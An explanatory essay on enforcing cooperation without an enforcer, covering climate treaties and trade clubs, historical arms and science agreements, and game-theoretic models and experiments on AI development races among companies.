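*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes that countries pay into a fund when they join and earn refunds by cutting emissions. A member that left would lose its refunds, so countries that have paid have a reason to stay and comply. But a country still has to be willing to make the first payment.

A trade ban works differently because it makes staying outside an agreement costly. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade with non-members in ozone-destroying chemicals or products containing them. They never had to impose the ban, since the prospect of it was enough to persuade countries to join.

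Suppose the treaty in the ten-country example also bans trade between members and outsiders, and each broken trading relationship lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.2. A country that joins when nobody else has ends up with −2.5. If six others have joined, it gets 0.5 by joining and 0.6 by staying out. If seven have, it gets 1.0 by joining and 0.7 by staying out, so joining is worthwhile, and its advantage grows with each further member. The ban has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point at eight members. A participation clause is now very useful, because a treaty that starts only when eight countries have ratified it protects the early ones from bearing the burden alone. The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with a participation clause, taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals,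 had ratified it.

Barrett (2016) concludes that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, so negotiators should look for problems they can turn into coordination problems. Technical standards sometimes allow this. For example, an agreement on oil pollution at sea required tankers of a new design, and coastal countries had good reason to keep other tankers out of their ports. Once enough ports were closed to the old design, shipowners had little use for it.

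Trade is fairly easy to police, unlike most problems, because it takes place between pairs of countries. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization later ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Europe could aim its tariffs at the United States alone, but if it stopped cutting emissions to punish the United States, it would harm everybody else as well.

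### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed using trade to enforce climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would each keep their domestic price of carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. The tariff is meant to make countries join, and Nordhaus thinks tariffs based on carbon content would do little to achieve that. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such tariffs would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

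Most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. But a small tariff can benefit a large importer, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. Members of an agreement would therefore be willing to carry out a threat to impose such a tariff.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions, using 2011 data. The table gives the United States' annual gain or loss, in billions of dollars, if the minimum carbon price is $25 a tonne and all other high-income countries are in the club.

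| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Tariff of 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off outside. With one, it is $44.1 billion better off inside.

Nordhaus then tried four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no country joined at any price.

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if everyone joins | Tariff needed |
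|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% captures all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% captures all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% captures nearly all of them |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring everyone in |

Raising a club's minimum carbon price can lower the world average. At medium tariffs, the average was lower with a $100 minimum than with a $50 one, because most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining. A club with few members also puts little pressure on outsiders, because they can sell their goods elsewhere. Across all the combinations with a tariff, the average region joined 68 per cent of the time. Canada joined in 88 per cent of cases, the European Union in 83, the United States in 70, China in 63, India in 53 and South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on coal, in 45.

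The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to forbid retaliation, but countries that expect to be targets would have to consent to the change. When the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and again in 2025, China responded with tariffs. Retaliation would affect the figures above considerably, because the United States' gain inside the club includes $36.7 billion from its tariffs on outsiders. Without that sum, the United States would still do better by joining than by staying out, but by only $7.4 billion.

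Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that when countries can retaliate, linking trade to a public good produces either another Prisoner's Dilemma or an assurance game, in which a failed attempt leaves countries with less trade and no more of the public good. In their laboratory experiment, groups tried the link more often but coordinated less well when any single player could impose it on the whole group. When the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point, groups tried it less often but succeeded more, and they did better overall.

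A climate club might not need all its members to charge the same carbon price. In a model by Iverson (2024), second-tier countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. This gives first-tier countries a reason to raise their own prices, because the second tier has to follow. In the model, the stable first tier contains only the United States and the European Union, and the world achieves about a third of the ideal reduction in emissions. That is four and a half times the reduction countries would make without coordinating, but achieving it depends on the United States wanting to lead.

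### Acting before there is a treaty

In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a World Bank paper, Ostrom (2009) argued that it was a mistake to wait for a global agreement. Cities, states, companies and households could start cutting emissions at once, she argued, and many would benefit from doing so. Suppose a cut costs a city 1 and brings it 0.3 through a better climate, as before, but also 0.8 through cleaner air and lower fuel bills. The city gains 0.1 even if nobody else acts. In 2008 Berkeley, California, offered to pay the up-front cost of solar panels and similar improvements, which owners would repay through their property taxes over 20 years. Applicants claimed all $1.5 million available within ten minutes.

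Many separate efforts also let people learn from one another. London began charging for driving in the city centre in 2003, and Stockholm and Milan later copied it. Learning can change countries' incentives if it makes action cheaper. In Barrett's example, no country cuts alone at a cost of 1, but every country would if the cost fell below 0.3. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent during the 2010s, after Germany and a few other countries subsidised them while they were still expensive.

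Ostrom added that large authorities make large mistakes. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod were about to collapse, but the Canadian government trusted its own model, which was wrong, and the stock collapsed in 1992. One of Kyoto's schemes paid companies in developing countries to destroy a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerants. The companies received more than €4.7 billion for work that should have cost about €100 million, and some produced more of the gas so they could be paid to destroy it.

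*Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole, 2015) argues that huge formal conferences are a poor place to build trust and that smaller, quieter meetings may do better. Its main example is a working group that the United States and China set up in April 2013. In November 2014, after nine months of private talks between officials, the two presidents announced a joint agreement. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak by 2030. The deal helped to prepare the way for the Paris Agreement of 2015. The officials may well have come to trust one another, but they could not bind the next president. Cole warned at the time that an American election could reverse the policy, and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, in 2020 and 2026.

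The usual objection to scattered efforts is leakage. If one region taxes its chemical industry, production may move to a region that doesn't, and the world gains little. Efforts can also duplicate each other. If a regional law already caps total emissions, a town that cuts its own may only free permits for a factory elsewhere. Ostrom herself listed leakage as a problem, along with inconsistent policies, free riding and poor certification. One study of 93 randomly chosen Kyoto projects found that most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge. Local enforcement also has limits. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2012) presents a model in which a shared resource's survival depends strongly on how far the institutions that punish overuse can reach.

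Ostrom's case is strongest for actions that bring local benefits or teach others something useful. But a city that insulates buildings to save money never faced a collective-action problem. The expensive emissions cuts that bring little local benefit remain after the cheap ones are made. The Paris Agreement relies on countries' voluntary pledges for these cuts too, and according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett thinks it fails to assure any country that the others will do their part.

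### Four agreements compared

Pollution treaties are one kind of agreement without an enforcer. Rival navies, competing scientists and Cold War enemies have also agreed to restrain themselves, with very different results.

| Agreement | Who could cheat | Who would see it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five governments | Rival navies, if the ship was large | Battleship building nearly stopped, cruiser building grew, and Japan left |
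| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Any government with suitable laboratories | Almost nobody | The Soviet Union expanded a secret programme |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Any laboratory that knew the technique | Colleagues, journals and funders | Scientists paused, then resumed under safety rules |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemical producers and smugglers | Customs officers and air-monitoring stations | Countries phased out the main chemicals |

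The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success. Twenty-four countries negotiated it, and *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* records that every member of the United Nations later ratified it. It covers chemicals that destroy ozone, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries agreed to end all CFC production by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Even secret production can be detected in the atmosphere, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened its inspections, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply.

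However, Barrett considers the starting conditions unusually favourable. The chemicals cause skin cancer by thinning the ozone layer, and replacing them was cheap, so each industrial country had good reason to ban them even if no other did. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the substitutes. The treaty mainly had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, and its payments and trade ban suited those tasks well.

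The Washington Naval Treaty dealt with a positional race. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. Together with France and Italy, they agreed to scrap many ships, to build almost no new battleships for ten years, and to limit the total tonnage of their battle fleets. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The countries' ranks didn't change much, and they all saved money. The treaty provided for no inspections, but battleships take years to build in shipyards where foreign attachés can see them. Any country that broke the limits could expect the others to start building again, and Japan knew that the United States could outbuild it.

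The treaty set a maximum size for cruisers but did not limit their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. Cheating on size was also easier with cruisers, because an observer on shore cannot tell that a ship is 1,000 tons too heavy, as several Japanese and Italian cruisers were. A conference in 1927 failed to limit the number of cruisers. A second treaty, in 1930, limited it for the three largest navies, but many Japanese officers had never accepted a smaller fleet than the American one. As they gained influence, Japan's government came to value a higher rank among the navies more than the savings from the limits. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began secretly building the *Yamato* behind screens. The battleship was nearly twice the treaty's maximum size.

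The recombinant DNA moratorium was an agreement among scientists. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes or new resistance to antibiotics might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded.

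Biologists had little to gain from secret experiments, because they earn credit by publishing. Few laboratories knew the technique, most depended on public money, and the pause was short. Later breaches of the rules came to light fairly quickly. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results, and a journalist later exposed the episode. Martin Cline lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without permission. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be much harder to reach in a field dominated by companies, which have their own reasons for secrecy and speed.

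The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Violations are also hard to identify from equipment, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and used new genetic engineering methods. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western experts believed them. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

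Inspections could have reassured each side as well as exposing the cheating. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would find a well-hidden programme.

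### What the successes had in common

The ozone treaty, the scientists' moratorium and, for about a decade, the limits on battleships all achieved their aims. In each case, others were likely to notice a serious violation in time to respond. Violators also stood to lose something they valued, such as trade, research grants or a lead that a richer rival could easily wipe out. And the parties gave up fairly little by holding back. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, governments saved money on ships, and biologists waited only a few months. The Biological Weapons Convention met neither of the first two conditions. Only a few parties mattered in each success, but that is not enough by itself, since few countries had large biological weapons programmes either.

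These conditions fit what the theory predicts, but four famous cases cannot confirm it. Suppose ten possible conditions have no effect on success, and each independently has an even chance of being present in any given case. The chance that a particular condition appears in all three successes and not in the failure is 1 in 16, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is nearly half. Anyone who already knows the outcomes can also choose which conditions to look for, and the comparison omits negotiations that collapsed before producing an agreement.

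The effects of different causes also cannot be separated in these cases. The Montreal Protocol had cheap substitutes, payments and a trade ban, and it might have succeeded with only two of them. One more case can also complicate the pattern. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Syria joined it in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, but international investigators later concluded that Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons.

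## Technology races: models and experiments

Countries have rarely used biological weapons, even though the treaty that bans them has no inspectors. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions one proposed reason, which is that such weapons are fairly likely to infect the people who use them. A race to develop a dangerous new technology can also endanger its own participants, but the danger comes from moving too fast, so it can arise even if nobody means any harm.

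A technology race is a collective-action problem if coming first brings a large prize, caution slows competitors down, and a disaster would harm all of them, including the careful ones. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both are fast, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins four times out of five. Each fast company may also cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows how much one company can expect to win.

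| Risk of disaster from each fast company | If the rival is careful: careful / fast | If the rival is fast: careful / fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 / 64 | 16 / 32 |
| 50% | 50 / 40 | 10 / 12.5 |
| 70% | 50 / 24 | 6 / 4.5 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, the companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by being fast whatever its rival does, so both end up with 32 instead of the 50 they would get if both were careful. At 50 per cent, each company does best to match the other, as in an assurance game. At 70 per cent, being careful is better whatever the rival does, so neither company races. The game changes at 37.5 and 60 per cent. People who disagree about how dangerous the technology is may therefore also disagree about which game the companies are playing.

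The table counts only what happens to the two companies. If both move fast and each brings a 20 per cent risk of disaster, the combined risk is 36 per cent. A disaster would also harm people who had no share in the prize.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c, which measures how quickly it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

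According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), every team gets 0 in a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much a team minds another team winning.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can narrowly overtake it by choosing s − Δ, for an expected payoff of s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It therefore stays behind only if s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance is 80 per cent.

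The next table gives the average chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Information makes it more dangerous because teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions to almost nothing. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams and enmity do the most harm when taking risks matters more than skill. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill would count for more, and two teams that knew nothing about each other's capabilities would take every precaution.

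### Why more companies can mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. In it, companies split limited resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed.

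Once the number of companies passes a critical point, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. In an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

The critical point also determines how giving each company more resources affects safety. AGI always arrives sooner, but the extra resources can make it safer when there are few companies and make it more dangerous when there are many. Restricting access to computer chips could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few companies. Companies in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each of them spend more on safety without falling behind.

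In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines how much competition speeds up AI companies. The model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies complete it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. One rule limiting the share of computing power each company spends on making AI more capable could extend the takeoff to 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

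The companies race partly to win the prize and partly because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Gan finds that the prize matters more. Removing the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the companies already counted all the danger would close less of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65 per cent. That average falls to 44 per cent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

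Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the companies would still race. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly. But if every company published its discoveries immediately, in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance everyone's technology, so each would bear all the danger its own work added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some results secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

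Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but is not evidence that competition is that strong.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In the models so far, companies choose a policy and stick to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Speeds range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a company's capability is its total past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

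The risk depends on how far the more capable company is above the threshold. At or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, both companies face a hazard (the rate at which disaster occurs) that either stays constant or rises as the distance grows. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing technology stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

A company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

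e^(αA − βB),

where α is greater than β and both are positive. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both race, both companies' profits grow at α − β. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, they grow at g(α − β). A disaster ends both companies' profits for good, but neither company counts the harm to anyone else.

Suppose both companies are exactly at the safety threshold. With a discount rate of r and an effective hazard of λ, the two choices are worth the following multiples of current yearly profit:

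- pacing forever: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- racing forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

(The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth when the hazard grows along the way.) Pacing is worth more if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04 a year, profits grow by 4 per cent a year when both companies race and 2 per cent when both pace. A hazard above 2 per cent a year outweighs the 2 percentage points of growth gained by racing. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, pacing is worth 12.5 times current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times current profit at a hazard of 1 per cent a year, 12.5 times at 2 per cent and 10 times at 4 per cent.

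A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, determines whether a company would hold back alone. If a company that is ahead stays at the threshold for a year instead of racing, it avoids a year of hazard but gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. It recovers part of this loss only if its rival also holds back, because the rival then advances more slowly too. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the second cutoff is 5 per cent a year.

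| Effective hazard per year | Equilibria | What the companies prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Only racing | Both prefer racing |
| 2% to 5% | Racing and pacing | Both prefer pacing |
| Above 5% | Only pacing | Both prefer pacing |

Between the cutoffs, the companies are in an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a company that is slightly ahead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

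Below the lower cutoff, the companies have no collective-action problem between them, because both do better by racing. People outside the companies may still prefer that they pace. At a hazard of 1.9 per cent a year, the companies would race despite a 17 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. If they counted some of the harm to other people, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

The companies could also sustain pacing by threatening, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, to race forever if either departs from the agreed pace. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when both companies prefer pacing to racing. But both would gain by forgiving a lapse, so the threat has the same weakness Barrett found in treaties.

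Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall from 2 and 5 per cent to 1 and 2.5 per cent. Companies give up less growth by waiting, so they will wait to avoid a smaller danger. If the hazard grows as companies move further above the threshold, more patient companies are also more willing to pace.

Whether the companies pace also depends on where they start. When one company is a little ahead, pacing requires it to let the other catch up. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the wait may be so long that the leader prefers to keep racing, even at hazard levels that would sustain pacing if the companies started at the threshold. The model also has only two companies, and safety advances at the same speed whatever they do.

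The 2 per cent figure is an illustration, not an estimate for AI, whose revenues have been growing much faster than 4 per cent a year. If the rates of profit growth, discounting and danger were all ten times as high, the cutoffs would be 20 and 50 per cent a year.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies often have more capable systems in the laboratory than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a rival that sees a company's new progress only when the company deploys it, L years later. A company that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. With a one-year lag and g at 0.5, that is half a year's progress at full speed. The rival can then race as well, but it never closes the gap, so the company that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

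The table gives the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium. It uses the same numbers as before and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 4% | 12.5 years |

Just above the lower cutoff, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so even a small secret lead is tempting. In an industry where everything happened ten times as fast, the 4.8 years would shrink to about six months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag in detecting cheating, because a company would hold back even if its rival could never catch it. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased systems would shorten the lag, making pacing possible in more cases.

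In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race between two companies, each of which can stop but never restart. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where, if they are equally advanced, another step by one of them would add at least as much danger as profit. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and companies that race forever are certain to cause a disaster.

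Each company may also suspect that its rival will never stop, however dangerous the race becomes. When this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the companies may either stop at once or race to disaster. When it is weak, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because a company that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to do so.

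Information about rivals increases the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model but usually reduces it in Fudenberg and Koh's. The difference is that teams in the first model choose their level of safety only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. Companies that can adjust as they go can also respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves. Publishing each company's progress is therefore more likely to help if the companies have time to respond.

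### Racing into a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, in a model first released in December 2025. Two countries or companies are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and succeeds with probability π, gaining a system worth V. If it fails, both sides lose D. In a winner-takes-all race, the payoffs are

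leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The comparison then depends only on whether πV is greater than I.

Suppose V is 40, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 200. The leader can expect −18 and the follower −40, so each side rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −378 and −400, and leading would still be better by 22. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, where leading starts to beat following, to 62.5, where the leader's expected payoff becomes positive. A worse disaster widens the region because it raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged.

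This result depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and that a player who waits will see the other deploy. The comparison therefore leaves out the case in which neither side deploys, where both would get 0, which is better than −18. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, cooperation becomes stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. A larger disaster can therefore deter a player who thinks the rival may hold back, but not one who is sure the rival will deploy.

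Players may be even more eager to lead if each thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a company believes that it would succeed with probability 0.8 and its rival with probability 0.7. With D at 200, its expected loss from a disaster is 60 if it follows, so the advantage of leading rises from 22 to 42. With D at 2,000, the advantage is 222. The people most worried about a disaster may therefore have the strongest reason to race.

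Tan considers two remedies. The first is a large deposit that a developer loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To offset the race completely, the deposit would have to be 2D, the combined loss to both players, which nobody could pay if the disaster were global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help. The second is a "windfall clause", a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In the example, giving the follower about 44 per cent of the value would delay deployment until the two players together could expect to gain from it. Someone would have to enforce the promise on a winner who, by assumption, has just become far more powerful than everyone else.

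### A race game for people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants recruited online were paired, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied.

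A player who won or tied also risked losing all their earnings. The maximum risk was set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and a player's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. In a nine-round race, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, a player who made a single unsafe move against a rival who was always safe would win the race and could expect about 99 points.

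Before collecting the data, the two researchers registered predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. But participants chose unsafe development about equally often at both risk levels, and their answers to a standard test of risk attitudes did not predict their choices.

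Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. In their main analysis, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. When players were level and had just chosen safe development, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds that they would choose unsafe development next by about 80 to 90 per cent. Players who started with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

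The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had made a safe move, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each additional step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Players who had just made an unsafe move themselves did not show the same pattern. Players also fell behind through their own and their rivals' earlier choices rather than being assigned to that position, so some other difference between players could explain the pattern.

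Unsafe moves in the experiment also endangered only the earnings of the player who made them. The results are therefore about competition under private risk, and are weak evidence about whether people would hold back to avoid a catastrophe that would strike both sides.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Most models showed a much narrower range of strategies than people did. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. A model can therefore make plausible moves without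 keeping track of the game, and its choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

### Which game is it?

People who argue about AI policy often assume a particular model of the race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, and everyone would prefer joint restraint. The first condition is more doubtful. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed arms races as stag hunts, because a state may prefer restraint when it expects others to show it.

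The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. Their statements fit an assurance game, but companies that intended to defect would have reason to say the same thing. The race experiment is slightly better evidence, because it measured choices rather than statements. An unsafe move always paid more within a round, yet many participants responded to what their rival had done, much like the conditional cooperators in public-goods games. However, the experiment may not reflect how companies behave, because its participants were strangers playing for small sums, with no shareholders to answer to.

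Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would depend on staying ahead of China. In the two-company example, suppose one company is ahead and would win four times out of five if both were fast, but a careful race would let the other catch up and make the odds even. At a risk of 20 per cent from each company, the leader can expect about 51 from a fast race and 50 from a careful one, so it slightly prefers the fast race. The company behind can expect about 13 instead of 50.

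*Against Racing to AGI* replies that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, offers most of the benefits at much lower risk. Much of this dispute is about facts. If each company posed a 30 per cent risk, the leader in the example would get only 39 from a fast race. Winning would also matter less if the loser kept a share of the benefits, or if the winner could not control what it had built. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, which is a good way to find out where they disagree.

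Talk of a race may also help to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage could undermine cooperation on safety. When the risk from each company is 40 per cent, the two-company example is an assurance game, in which being careful is the better choice only if the rival is at least 75 per cent likely to be careful too. A company that was 80 per cent sure of its rival would start to race if speeches and headlines lowered its confidence to 70 per cent, and its rival could then cite that as proof of a race. When the risk is 20 per cent, the same talk would change nothing, because both companies would race anyway. Avoiding the word "race" would also not stop a rival determined to win.

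Critics of slowing down point out that these models mostly leave out the benefits of competition. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' expected payoff and does not count what customers would lose by waiting more than four extra years for better AI. Fudenberg and Koh mention the objection that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies. A truce that competitors would welcome is not necessarily good for anyone else, as with shops that would like to agree on prices.

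Competition can also make products safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest a good deal in safety, because safety is hard to separate from quality. A chatbot that invents facts annoys customers, so its maker has reason to fix it. But the paper also concludes that companies are neglecting the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes. Customers can't compare companies' records on a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and a company that spends money preventing one may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

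## Can these mechanisms slow the race in artificial intelligence?

In 2026 several heads of AI companies said publicly that their industry was moving too fast. By December this had led to outside inspectors at two companies, a voluntary accord and a disclosed delay to one new model, but no enforceable limit on speed.

### From a staff letter to a training delay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They feared that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it, and noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the most advanced AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

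*Pacing the Frontier* later reached 1,386 signatures. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, much as Chwe thought public ceremonies do.

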